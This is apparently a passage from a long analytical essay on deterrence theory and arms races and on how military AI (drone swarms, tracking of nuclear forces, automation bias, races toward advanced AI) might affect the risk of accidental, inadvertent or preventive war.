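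The 91 per cent figure is only as reliable as the estimate of 1 in 100 used to calculate it. If the rival has no plan to attack, every alarm is false. The sensor has about a 3 per cent chance of giving at least one false alarm during a month-long crisis, and the government would read any such alarm as a 91 per cent chance of attack. A crisis may also make the sensor less reliable, because both sides fly more aircraft and move more missiles. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1 day in 100, an alarm means only a 50 per cent chance of attack, but a commander who does not know that the rate has changed will still believe the chance is 91 per cent.

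Adding warning systems also produced the spiral of fear that Schelling's first model lacked. Operators who accept weaker evidence of an attack will miss fewer real attacks but raise more false alarms, such as mistaking seagulls for bombers. A government that becomes more afraid of attack has good reason to accept weaker evidence. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which usually gives its rival a reason to accept weaker evidence too. Both are acting rationally, but both end up in more danger than if they had kept stricter standards. Schelling calculated that two states with the same small chance of attacking deliberately could be safer without warning systems, provided that a successful surprise attack was worth less to them than peace. He doubted that they could enforce an agreement to require stronger evidence, because neither could observe how long the other would wait to be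 sure. He suggested that the richer state might do better to pay for improvements to its rival's warning system.

Alerts add to the time pressure. A state that expects an attack can put its bombers in the air and its crews on duty around the clock, but aircraft run out of fuel and crews get tired. Schelling pointed out that an enemy might wait for the bombers to land. A government at peak readiness therefore knows it will soon be weaker, and may feel it has to strike or reach a settlement within days.

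The rival's precautions can also look like the start of an attack. Schelling quoted the Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko, who described how meteors on a radar screen might lead Moscow to send its bombers towards the United States. If the Americans did the same, the two fleets would notice each other over the Arctic and each would conclude that the attack was real. Both governments would want to recall their bombers, but each would need proof within hours or less that the other was doing so. Schelling argued that they should arrange ways to provide it before a crisis.

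### Always and never

Armed forces can add checks to guard against false alarms and rogue officers, but every check is one more thing that can fail when a government needs to fire. The political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) described this problem to the United States Senate as the always/never dilemma, in which nuclear weapons must always fire when a legitimate authority orders it and never fire otherwise. He warned that there were no simple solutions, and that a change to the system might have side effects nobody would understand until crews had thoroughly exercised it.

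Suppose an officer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing without an order and a 1 in 50 chance of failing to fire when ordered. If two officers must act together, and their errors are independent, the chance of an unauthorised launch falls to 1 in a million. But the chance that a real order goes unfulfilled nearly doubles, to about 1 in 25. If either officer can fire alone, the chance of an unfulfilled order falls to 1 in 2,500, while the chance of an unauthorised launch rises to about 1 in 500. Better training or equipment might reduce both kinds of error, but with the same crew and equipment, reducing one increases the other.

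During the Cold War, the demands on the "always" side were extreme. The blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan, who wrote that American political leaders had asked the military to do the impossible by wanting forces that could destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, on any day and in every conceivable circumstance.

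How a government balances the two demands depends partly on what its rival can attack. A government can let only a few people order weapons fired, and take its time deciding, if nobody can reach its leaders or cut their communications. If a surprise attack might kill the leaders, it has a reason to let local commanders fire without them. Arceneaux, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, argues that states which delegate this power early in a crisis endanger stability. Press likewise warns in *NC3 and Crisis Instability* (2019) that states with vulnerable command systems may take risky steps to protect their arsenals during a crisis or war. A weapon that threatens a rival's headquarters can therefore make an accident more likely on the rival's side, even if its owner never uses it and controls it perfectly.

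### Using the risk on purpose

The risk of accidental war is harder to reduce because states can use it to make their threats believable. A threat to start a nuclear war over a minor quarrel is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state takes a step that might lead to war whether or not it wants one. If a man in a rowing boat threatens to drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows, the companion will not believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat and might capsize it by accident, the companion may well pick up the oars.

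The purest form of the threat would be a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and sets off a total war if a certain number comes up. The state shows its rival the box, starts it, and explains that nobody can stop it until the rival gives way. If the risk is 1 per cent a week, a rival who holds out for ten weeks has run a risk of nearly 10 per cent. No government has such a box, but Schelling thought that a limited war or a military alert could create the same kind of risk, because nobody fully controls what happens next. Officials misread each other, local commanders act on their own judgement, and a decision may depend on who happens to be present. He pictured the brink of war as a slope that gets steeper, on which a person can slip while trying hard not to, and defined brinkmanship as deliberately stepping onto it.

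On this view, a small force can deter even if it would lose. American troops in Europe could not be sure of stopping a Soviet invasion, but fighting them would have exposed the Soviet Union to a risk of general war. Schelling believed the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 succeeded because it was risky.

If Schelling was right, the risk of an accident is part of how deterrence works. Clear communications and firm central control make a crisis safer, but they also make it safer for the rival to hold out. Schelling noted that too much safety could weaken a threat. A state that relies on shared danger therefore has a reason to leave some of it in place, and its rival may be doing the same. Getting through one crisis does not show that the risk was small. Schelling compared that inference to surviving a round of Russian roulette and deciding that the game is harmless.

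### Small wars between states with secure arsenals

In 1965 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder described the stability-instability paradox of nuclear deterrence. If both sides can retaliate after any attack, neither will start a nuclear war on purpose, so each may feel safe starting a small conventional one.

More frequent small wars can cancel out the benefit of safer arsenals. Suppose two rivals fight a small war once every 50 years on average, and each war has a 5 per cent chance of becoming nuclear. Their yearly risk of nuclear war is 0.1 per cent. If they then make their arsenals more secure, the chance that a small war becomes nuclear might fall to 1 per cent. But if this encourages them to fight once every 10 years, the yearly risk is still 0.1 per cent, and they have five times as many small wars.

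The paradox depends on leaders believing that they can keep a small war small. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) describes strategists who wanted to prevent that belief by "coupling" conventional war to nuclear war, though they avoided saying that this meant making things less stable. Political scientists dispute whether the paradox operates in practice. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999. Trager cites a debate between Paul Kapur and Sumit Ganguly over whether the tests prompted such fighting or it happened despite them.

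A recent formal model shows how the length of a small war affects its danger. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, assumes that neither side would start a nuclear war over the issue in dispute, but that a conventional war between them could become nuclear by accident at any moment. Let n be the rate at which such accidents occur, p the defender's chance of winning the conventional war, and α a number that sets how quickly conventional wars end. The chance that the war becomes nuclear is then

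n / (n + α / (p(1 − p)))

The term α / (p(1 − p)) is the rate at which the war would otherwise end. It is lowest when the two sides are evenly matched, because neither has much reason to stop. If n is 0.05 a year and α is 0.25, an evenly matched war ends conventionally at a rate of 1 a year and has about a 5 per cent chance of becoming nuclear. If one side instead has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the rate is 2.8 a year and the chance of nuclear war is below 2 per cent.

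This gives states a reason to fight quickly and with overwhelming force, which is how Schram explains the Soviet repression of the Hungarian uprising in 1956. He also finds that nuclear risk can make deterrence harder. Both the challenger and the defender have more to fear from a war that might become nuclear, so the defender may need larger conventional forces to make its threat to fight credible. Schram's model does not cover whether rapid decisions themselves make escalation more likely, a question he leaves to later research. A faster war leaves fewer days for accidents to happen, but it also leaves less time to recognise them when they do.

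### When more weapons make peace safer

The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel wanted to know why nuclear weapons seem to have helped keep the peace in the Cold War, while automatic rifles seem to have fuelled civil wars in Africa. In their model, from *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2008), two groups repeatedly decide whether to attack. They enjoy the benefits of peace as long as both hold back. Once either attacks, a war begins and they cannot return to peace.

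If each group knows exactly what peace is worth to both, only greed matters. Peace can last if attacking a peaceful rival is worth less than lasting peace, and more weapons always help because they make war worse for the attacker. But if the groups have even slightly different information about the value of peace, neither can be sure what the other will do, and fear matters too. Chassang and Padro i Miquel prove that peace between equals then survives only if the gain from keeping peace with a peaceful rival is greater than the gain from striking when the rival strikes. Each group must therefore prefer to hold back when it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the other will attack. Of the two cases at the start of this section, the state with a 60 per cent threshold passes this test and the state with a 30 per cent threshold fails it.

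The invented numbers below show how adding weapons can first undermine peace and then restore it.

| | Few weapons | More weapons | Weapons that destroy almost everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting peace | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| War after striking a peaceful rival | 70 | 60 | −980 |
| War after both strike at once | 50 | 30 | −990 |
| War after only the rival strikes | 30 | −20 | −1,000 |
| Gain from keeping peace with a peaceful rival | 30 | 40 | 1,080 |
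| Gain from striking when the rival strikes | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Can peace last? | Yes | No | Yes |

From the first column to the second, attacking a peaceful rival becomes less attractive, as a believer in deterrence would expect. But suffering a surprise attack becomes much worse, and the added fear raises the incentive to strike first by more than the reduced temptation lowers it. In the last column, both sides lose nearly everything no matter who strikes first, so neither has a reason to attack out of greed or fear.

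The result depends on several assumptions. Striking first is always better than striking at the same moment, which is always better than being struck first. Arsenals are fixed in advance, so the model does not cover the race to build them. The groups are rational and do not bargain, and nothing malfunctions. Huge arsenals also keep the peace only if the advantage of striking at the same moment as the rival, instead of after it, shrinks to its minimum as arsenals grow very large. That condition fails if a state can destroy its rival's whole arsenal in one blow. Chassang and Padro i Miquel offer the model to explain the contrast between nuclear weapons and rifles, and do not test it on data about wars.

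They also find that peace may last between groups of very unequal strength where two equals would fight. The stronger group has little to fear from a surprise attack, and the weaker one has little to gain from launching one. The weaker group still needs enough weapons to deter the stronger one from conquering it. Matching a rival's forces may therefore not always be the safe course.

### Waltz's case for nuclear caution

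The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz went much further in defence of deterrence, arguing in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries might make the world more peaceful. He thought that governments start wars carelessly when they expect to lose little. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in the 1850s because they expected an easy victory, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev were extremely careful over Cuba in 1962. Waltz argued that leaders facing a nuclear war doubt whether their country will survive, not just whether they will win, and that this doubt is enough to restrain them even if they think retaliation is possible rather than certain.

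For the same reason, Waltz doubted that anyone would try to destroy even a small nuclear arsenal in a surprise attack. Warheads are easy to hide and move, and an attacker would have to be sure of finding every one. During the Cuban crisis, the American air force promised that it could destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but it would not guarantee the rest. A state that can retaliate also does not need to match its rival missile for missile, so Waltz expected nuclear weapons to slow arms races. His argument is a reason to doubt the second link as well as the third.

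Waltz did not dismiss reciprocal fear. He thought Soviet leaders might plausibly attack the United States if they believed an American strike was coming. He thought it silly to suppose that they would attack because of a revolt at home, which the strategist Albert Wohlstetter had imagined as a possible trigger, along with defeat abroad. Waltz expected other governments to see the danger of reciprocal fear too and take care not to frighten a nuclear state that was already in trouble. To do so, they would need to know how frightened it was, which Jervis and Butterfield thought governments were bad at judging.

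Waltz set three requirements for a deterrent force. Part of it must appear able to survive an attack and strike back, its survival must not depend on firing quickly in response to what may be a false alarm, and nobody must be able to set it off by accident or without authority. A force that meets all three removes most of the danger that worried Schelling. They agreed on much of this, and Schelling wanted each superpower to have missile submarines that the other could not find.

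Under the right conditions, having more missiles can make a disarming first strike harder. Schelling imagined a state that needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, against a rival whose missiles each have an even chance of destroying one of them. If the state has 200, the rival needs slightly more than 200 to bring it below 100. If it has 400, the rival needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. Larger starting arsenals therefore make it harder for either side to gain a first-strike capability by cheating or racing. The calculation fails if one missile can destroy several others, or if the rival can see which of its shots have missed and fire again.

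Waltz's case is therefore strongest when both sides know that enough weapons will survive any first strike, and when both can wait out an alarm without losing the ability to retaliate. Schelling's fears are most justified when forces are vulnerable to attack, when leaders or their communications are easy to destroy, or when a weapon is mainly useful for destroying the other side's weapons before they can fire. A country can be in both positions at once, for example if it has submarines that can wait for weeks and bombers that must take off within minutes.

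Secure retaliation removes the reward for striking first but does less to prevent accidents. Waltz expected governments to keep control of their weapons because they have every incentive to do so, but that incentive does not eliminate mechanical faults or the always/never dilemma. Sagan, his main opponent in a long debate, doubted that military organisations could be so reliable. Arms Control Wonk (2009) called the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. If the risk of accidental nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, the risk over 50 years is about 39 per cent, because the chance of avoiding such a war for all 50 years is 0.99 to the power of 50. If the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, the 50-year risk is about 5 per cent. Neither Waltz's theory nor Schelling's provides an estimate of the yearly risk.

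Waltz's reassurance also applies only to weapons that threaten a country's survival. He wrote that states with conventional weapons go to war knowing that their suffering will be limited even if they lose. If he is right, forces that could cripple a rival's air bases or fleet without endangering its cities would make it advantageous to strike first, but would not create the fear that, in his view, makes nuclear powers careful.

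## Theory: what AI changes in the argument

Most AI weapons are conventional, so Waltz's reassurance does not apply to them. Many writers on military AI worry more broadly that AI changes the conditions on which the older theories depend: the cost of attack compared with defence, the chance of telling a rival's defensive arms from its offensive ones, the time leaders have to decide, and the survival of nuclear forces. Sceptics often reply that AI helps the other side just as much.

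### Attack and defence as numbers grow

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) showed in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* why the balance between two rivals can change even when both double their forces. They studied technologies that give both sides more of what they already have, such as cheap drones and software that finds flaws in other software. They found that such growth often helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

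Their cyber model concerns "zero days", which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose the defender's systems contain N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. If the two search independently, each flaw the attacker finds has a (N − D)/N chance of having escaped the defender. As long as neither side has found every flaw, the attacker can therefore expect to hold this many usable ones:

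A × (N − D)/N

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the numbers rise and then fall.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

Better tools for finding flaws help the attacker until each side is finding half of them, and after that they help the defender. If a system has ten flaws and the defender has found five, an attacker has to find two to expect one that the defender missed, but has to find all ten if the defender has found nine.

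Nobody can say where real networks lie on this curve, because nobody can count undiscovered flaws. The model also leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding, and it treats a flaw as closed once the defender finds it, although a power station may run old software for years. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender. The question is still unsettled. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments from earlier work that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders.

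Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in ground invasions. In a simple example, a border has ten crossing points, each with room for one unit of troops per side, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength to break through. If each side has two units, the defender has to spread them across the border, with 0.2 at each point. The attacker can put a full unit at each of two points and get 1.2 units across. If each side has five units, the defender has 0.5 at each point and nothing gets through. France built the Maginot Line along only part of its frontier, partly because of the cost, and Germany went around it in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

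Whether drone swarms follow this pattern depends on whether a defender can fill the air around a target with defences. A defender probably cannot do this against missiles. Suppose each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping a missile and the defender fires two at each one. Then 4 per cent get through, an average of 0.4 missiles out of 10 but 40 out of 1,000. Firing ever more interceptors does not solve the problem, because they start to get in one another's way. Defensive drones might close the gaps, because they could hover, coordinate their movements and stop several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain. *Swords and Shields*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, also expects swarms to threaten air defences, but adds that AI can improve those defences, putting piloted aircraft in more danger.

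All this covers only growth in numbers. In a shorter essay, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe warn that new kinds of weapon are much harder to predict, because armies discover how to use them by trial and error. Their models also leave out the advantage of moving first, so they bear more on the second link of the argument, whether rivals will race, than on the third, whether the resulting forces reward striking first. Drones might be poor at conquering territory but still reward a surprise attack, for example if both sides keep theirs in a few warehouses.

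A shift in advantage towards attack does not always make states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is much easier than attack, and worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they then need large arsenals to deter each other and fight large wars when deterrence fails. When attack has a great advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and cheaper. This finding addresses concerns about the cost of such wars, but not about their frequency.

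### Software that looks the same from outside

An analyst can count missile silos in a satellite photograph but cannot see what a drone's software permits. Suppose a state keeps 1,000 armed drones on its coast and promises that none will fire without a person's approval. A photograph can confirm the number of drones but not the promise, because engineers could remove the approval step overnight without changing how the drones look. A cautious rival therefore has to plan for the possibility that the drones will fire without approval.

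This makes reassurance harder as well. In Kydd's theory, restraint reassures a rival only if an aggressor would be reluctant to show the same restraint. An aggressor would readily leave out a function that engineers can restore overnight, so leaving it out is poor evidence of peaceful intentions. The state could let inspectors read the code, but they might learn how to defeat the drones. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy until 2024, adds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that openness about AI could help a rival make its own weapons more reliable, and therefore more effective. He also points out that a government has trouble proving that a software accident really was one. Rivals may therefore not believe a state that truthfully says its drone fired by mistake.

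AI can also make rivals easier to watch. Johnson (2021) suggests in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* that image recognition could monitor missile factories and test ranges and pick out suspicious troop movements, with fewer inspectors on the ground. This would help most with things that are already visible. Governments could probably verify a treaty limit on the number of armed drones, but would struggle to verify a limit on how independently the drones operate.

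### Two swarms and a few seconds

Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that two hostile swarms operating close together could start fighting before any person understood why. Software might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame and respond within seconds.

A hypothetical case shows how this could happen. A northern and a southern state each keep a drone swarm over the same strait, and both have given their drones rules that sound defensive. If a rival's drone makes an attack run, the drones spread out and switch on targeting radar. They jam any drone that aims such a radar, and they return fire. A drone that loses contact with its operators is also allowed to fire at whatever is jamming it.

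1. A northern drone swerves to avoid some birds and heads straight for the southern swarm.
2. After two seconds, the southern software classifies the swerve as an attack run. The southern drones spread out and switch on their targeting radars.
3. After three seconds, the northern drones detect the radars and start jamming.
4. After five seconds, the jamming has cut the southern drones off from their operators, and they shoot at the jammers.
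5. After eight seconds, the surviving northern drones shoot back.
6. After about 30 seconds, an officer on each side sees the first alert. Most of the drones are gone, and each side's records show that the other made the first hostile move.

The only mistake was in classifying the swerve, and everything else followed rules that a careful officer might have approved. The loss of some drones need not lead to war, and people would still decide what to do next. But they would be relying on records that show the other side at fault, and they might fear losing the rest of their forces as quickly. Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (2019) treats the pressure that speed puts on leaders in a crisis as one of the main ways autonomous weapons could undermine stability.

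Paul Scharre, a former American soldier and Pentagon official, calls such a clash a "flash war", after the sudden crashes that trading software has caused on stock markets. In *Army of None* (2018) he describes two booksellers on Amazon who in 2011 let software set their prices for a biology book about flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, while the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round multiplied the price by about 1.27, and it rose to more than 23 million dollars. Richardson's runaway arms race grows in the same way, with each response larger than the step that caused it. The book prices changed about once a day, so the sellers had weeks to notice. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices move too fast, but Scharre points out that no outside authority could halt a fight between two armies.

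Each army could build a pause into its own drones, but if they wait ten seconds for a person's approval and the rival's do not, it may lose its swarm. It could instead program them to retreat when the situation is unclear, but a rival that discovered this could push them back by bluffing. An analyst whom Rodriguez interviewed described a possible tipping point, after which combat would be too fast for people to respond at all.

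Speed in conventional war may also affect nuclear forces. Horowitz writes in his 2026 article that leaders may fear losing a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then prepare to launch them as soon as they receive a warning, or authorise commanders in advance to use them. Haste also pushes people towards the quick, intuitive judgements that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1 thinking.

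Horowitz notes, however, that software that detects a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time. Armed forces also want weapons that work, and leaders dislike giving up control over whether a conflict escalates. These counterarguments are more convincing for nuclear weapons than for small drones. Automating a nuclear launch risks catastrophe to save a few minutes, but a commander who automates a drone swarm risks a skirmish and may worry more about losing the swarm to a faster enemy.

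### Finding and hiding nuclear forces

AI might take away states' confidence that enough of their submarines and missile trucks would survive an attack. Drones could watch missile trucks for long periods, and software could combine the drones' pictures with other intelligence fast enough to follow each truck almost in real time. Seabed sensors could detect submarines passing through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

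Horowitz doubts that this would be enough for a disarming strike. After finding a truck, the attacker has to send the truck's position to a missile, and the missile has to arrive before the truck moves away. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 13 kilometres in 20 minutes. Underwater drones have little power and communicate badly, and watching even a few narrow passages would take so many sensors that navies would need better batteries and electronics as well as better AI.

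The attacker also has to destroy every launcher. If it has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, it has only about an 8 per cent chance of destroying them all. Even at 99 per cent, it has about a 40 per cent chance of missing at least one. These figures assume that the chances are independent, which would be wrong if a single advance in software exposed every launcher at once.

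In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation argues that AI is also a tool for deception, and that the side that hides may gain more from it than the side that searches. Techniques for recognising a missile truck can help engineers design decoys and false signals that resemble one. Suppose a state has 50 launchers and 450 convincing decoys, and its rival has 200 warheads that never miss. The rival can expect to destroy 20 launchers, leaving 30 to retaliate. If the rival's software could rule out nine-tenths of the decoys, only 95 possible targets would remain, and the 200 warheads could destroy them all.

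Geist's case therefore depends on the deceivers keeping up. They have an advantage, because an attacker must trust its software completely before it starts such a war and cannot test it in advance against every trick the defender has prepared. But widespread decoys and false signals also make an innocent event easier to misread, even as they make a disarming strike less tempting.

Fear of AI tracking can do harm even if the tracking would fail. Johnson reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often because they rely on old or inaccurate figures. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) show a similar fear on the American side in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written for Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. They worry that AI will find ways to defeat American nuclear forces faster than the United States can adapt, since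 construction of its newest missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish only in 2031. Because they are uncertain what AI might do to retaliation, they think it safer to prepare many different means of attack, including some that the country has developed but chosen not to deploy, though they admit that this could invite a destabilising arms race.

### Johnson on inadvertent escalation

Johnson traces inadvertent escalation to actions that one state considers harmless but that cross a line its rival considers important. He builds on *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), in which the political scientist Barry Posen attributed such escalation to the security dilemma, confusion in war and offensive military plans. Johnson argues that AI makes all three worse.

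Suppose the United States and China are fighting a conventional war over Taiwan. American commanders use AI to find the command centres that direct Chinese missiles, and destroy them to protect American ships. China keeps its conventional and nuclear missile forces close together, so the strikes also damage its ability to control nuclear weapons. The Americans think the war is still conventional, but Chinese leaders may see the strikes as the start of an attempt to disarm them, and feel pressure to use their nuclear weapons before they lose them. Johnson adds that people tend to take larger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, so leaders who feared losing Taiwan or their own power might gamble.

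A hostile government or a third party could add to the confusion with false reports and faked images. After a terrorist attack in Indian-controlled Kashmir in 2019, during an election campaign, doctored pictures spread on social media and inflamed calls for retaliation against Pakistan. Johnson also thinks AI disturbs the shared sense of which acts are more serious. During the Cold War, the strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs. Even if rivals both used Kahn's ladder, they could disagree about where to place a cyberattack on a satellite that serves both conventional and nuclear forces.

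Johnson describes possible routes to nuclear war without estimating how likely any of them is. Posen had worked out most of the Taiwan mechanism without reference to AI, so what AI adds is more targets, more speed and more false information. Johnson also sees benefits in AI. China has fewer advanced sensors than the United States or Russia, and better early warning could help it tell a conventional attack from a nuclear one. AI could also find weaknesses in nuclear command networks before an intruder did.

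### When people trust the machines too much or too little

The main idea of Horowitz's 2026 article is that the optimists and the pessimists may both be right, at different times. He separates how reliable a technology is from how reliable people think it is, and describes three periods.

| Period | Beliefs compared with reality | Main danger with nuclear warning |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | People think the technology is better than it is | Officers accept a false alarm |
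| Trust gap | People think it is worse than it is | Officers ignore software that has correctly recognised a false alarm |
| Calibration | Beliefs roughly match reality | Both mistakes become less likely |

In their initial enthusiasm, users treat the new technology as a cure for everything and stop looking for errors. When it disappoints them, they lose faith, and they may keep distrusting it after engineers have fixed its faults. Horowitz's example of a trust gap is the American Civil War, in which leading Union generals preferred the muzzle-loading rifles their soldiers knew to breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked well. Experience and training eventually bring users' beliefs about a technology into line with its performance.

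Horowitz considers the first period the most dangerous. An officer who overrates a warning system makes the same mistake as the commander in the earlier example who did not know the false-alarm rate had risen. Leaders who overrate their surveillance may take chances in a crisis, believing they can see everything the rival is doing. The worst case is a technology good enough for armed forces to adopt but still seriously unreliable. Armed forces will not adopt the technology if progress is very slow, and very fast progress may remove its faults before they cause an accident.

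He presents the three periods as a rough model. Some technologies, such as DVD players, improved steadily without a cycle of hype and disappointment. People who know little about AI may overrate it while experts do not. A little distrust can be useful, because it keeps officers alert to errors in a system that is usually right.

The hopeful end of the model is harder to apply to nuclear warning, because calibration requires experience. No state has recorded a large missile attack by another nuclear power, so engineers have to train warning software on simulated attacks. Officers can learn how often the software raises false alarms, but not how it would perform in a real attack. If armed forces also replaced the software every few months, their officers' experience might apply only to the previous version.

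Horowitz also argues that a state's willingness to take dangerous risks with AI depends mainly on how confident it is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, with less confident states taking greater risks. Suppose an automatic launch system would raise a state's chance of retaliating to 97 per cent, but would have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of firing by mistake. A state with many submarines might already have a 95 per cent chance of retaliating, so it would gain only two percentage points by accepting that danger. A state with few missiles and a vulnerable headquarters might have a 30 per cent chance, and would gain 67 points.

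This could explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks, while Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Outsiders dispute how close Poseidon is to deployment. Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than states with secure forces do. Autocrats have another motive, because they may fear that their officers would disobey a launch order, and automation would leave fewer people able to refuse.

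Horowitz says only future evidence can settle whether states will behave this way. If they do, a state that uses AI to hunt for a rival's missiles may push the rival into automating its response.

### Striking before a rival gets ahead

AI could also lead a government to start a preventive war, out of fear that its rival will soon be stronger. Such a war would be deliberate and could start without a false alarm or a faulty drone.

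James Fearon explained in 1995 why two rational governments might be unable to avoid such a war. Suppose they dispute something worth 100, and a war would do 20 worth of damage to each. Today each has an even chance of winning, so a war is worth 50 − 20, or 30, to either. In two years, one of them will have only a 10 per cent chance. A war will then be worth 10 − 20, or −10, to it, so it will accept almost any terms to avoid one. Its rival could promise today to let it keep 40 for ever, and both would be better off than if they fought. But once the rival was stronger, it would have no reason to keep the promise. The weakening state may therefore choose to fight now, for an expected 30, rather than be left with almost nothing later.

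This motive is stronger when the expected shift is more sudden and complete. Some researchers expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI research so quickly that a lead of a few months becomes decisive. *Against racing to AGI* lists preventive war among the main dangers of a race towards human-level AI, especially if the leading state will not or cannot commit to not dominating the others.

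Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a government would act on this motive. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. Still, the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a state might take a similar risk if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself. They add that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race would make a crisis there more dangerous.

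### Deterring rivals by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using the threat of preventive attack as a deterrent. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call the proposal "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under it, a state would not try to gain sole control of a dominant AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

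Sabotage could start with spying and covert interference in the training of a model. If that failed, rivals could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies and, as a last resort, bomb them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that something like this situation already exists, because large AI projects are vulnerable and no major power would let another gain dominance. They argued that governments should make it more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals see more of what they are doing.

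Critics replied within weeks that the analogy with nuclear deterrence is weak. In the Cold War, each side threatened to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which nobody could miss. Under this proposal, a state has to act first, against research that its owner may describe as commercial. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that states can't see each other's progress clearly enough, and can't be sure that sabotage would do more than delay it. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND also questioned the comparison with mutual assured destruction. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was more sympathetic to the aim, but set out changes the proposal would need to work as deterrence.

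The threat of sabotage also gives governments a reason to bury their data centres, spread their work across many sites or keep their progress secret. Each step protects the project and makes rivals less certain of what it can do, so they may decide to strike while they still can. Supporters can reply that states would be tempted to sabotage one another even without an agreed doctrine, and that clear rules would at least make their actions easier to predict.

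Nobody has yet defined how far an AI project must go to justify an attack. Generous and colleagues write that it is unclear what states' red lines on AI are, how escalatory an attack on AI infrastructure would be, and whether AI companies and their scientists would be lawful targets in wartime. A rival might intend an attack as a limited warning, but the victim might take it as the start of a war.

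Suppose a company starts training a large commercial model in a data centre where its government rents space for military logistics. A rival country sees the electricity use jump, concludes that an intelligence explosion may be under way, and hacks the cooling system to delay the work. The hack also takes down the military's logistics software. The first country's generals have to consider that someone is crippling their supply system before an invasion, so they put their forces on alert. The sabotage was a deliberate preventive attack, but a resulting war would be inadvertent escalation, because neither government meant to start one. If the cooling system had failed by itself and the generals had blamed the rival, the resulting war would be accidental.

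## History and statistics: arms races and the wars that did or did not follow

The theories explain how two frightened states could arm against each other and end up fighting, but not how often this has happened. Three past arms races provide evidence on the first three links of the argument. Britain and Germany competed at sea before 1914, while the armies of Europe prepared to attack. The United States armed between 1957 and 1961 against a Soviet missile lead that did not exist, and the two superpowers then spent almost 30 years adding to their arsenals. Only the first race ended in war between the rivals. In all three, governments said they were afraid, but some also had ambitions, and politicians, officers and manufacturers gained from the spending. The more these other motives drove the races, the less the rivals could have achieved by reassuring each other.

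### Britain and Germany at sea

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office, persuaded parliament to pass laws in 1898 and 1900 for a large battle fleet. He argued that the fleet would deter Britain even if it could not beat the Royal Navy, because Britain would lose so many ships defeating it that France or Russia could then threaten Britain. He expected Britain to avoid war and make concessions overseas as a result. This "risk theory" is an early example of the first link, but it also shows how hard it is to separate deterrence from ambition, because Tirpitz wanted to restrain Britain so that Germany could become a world power.

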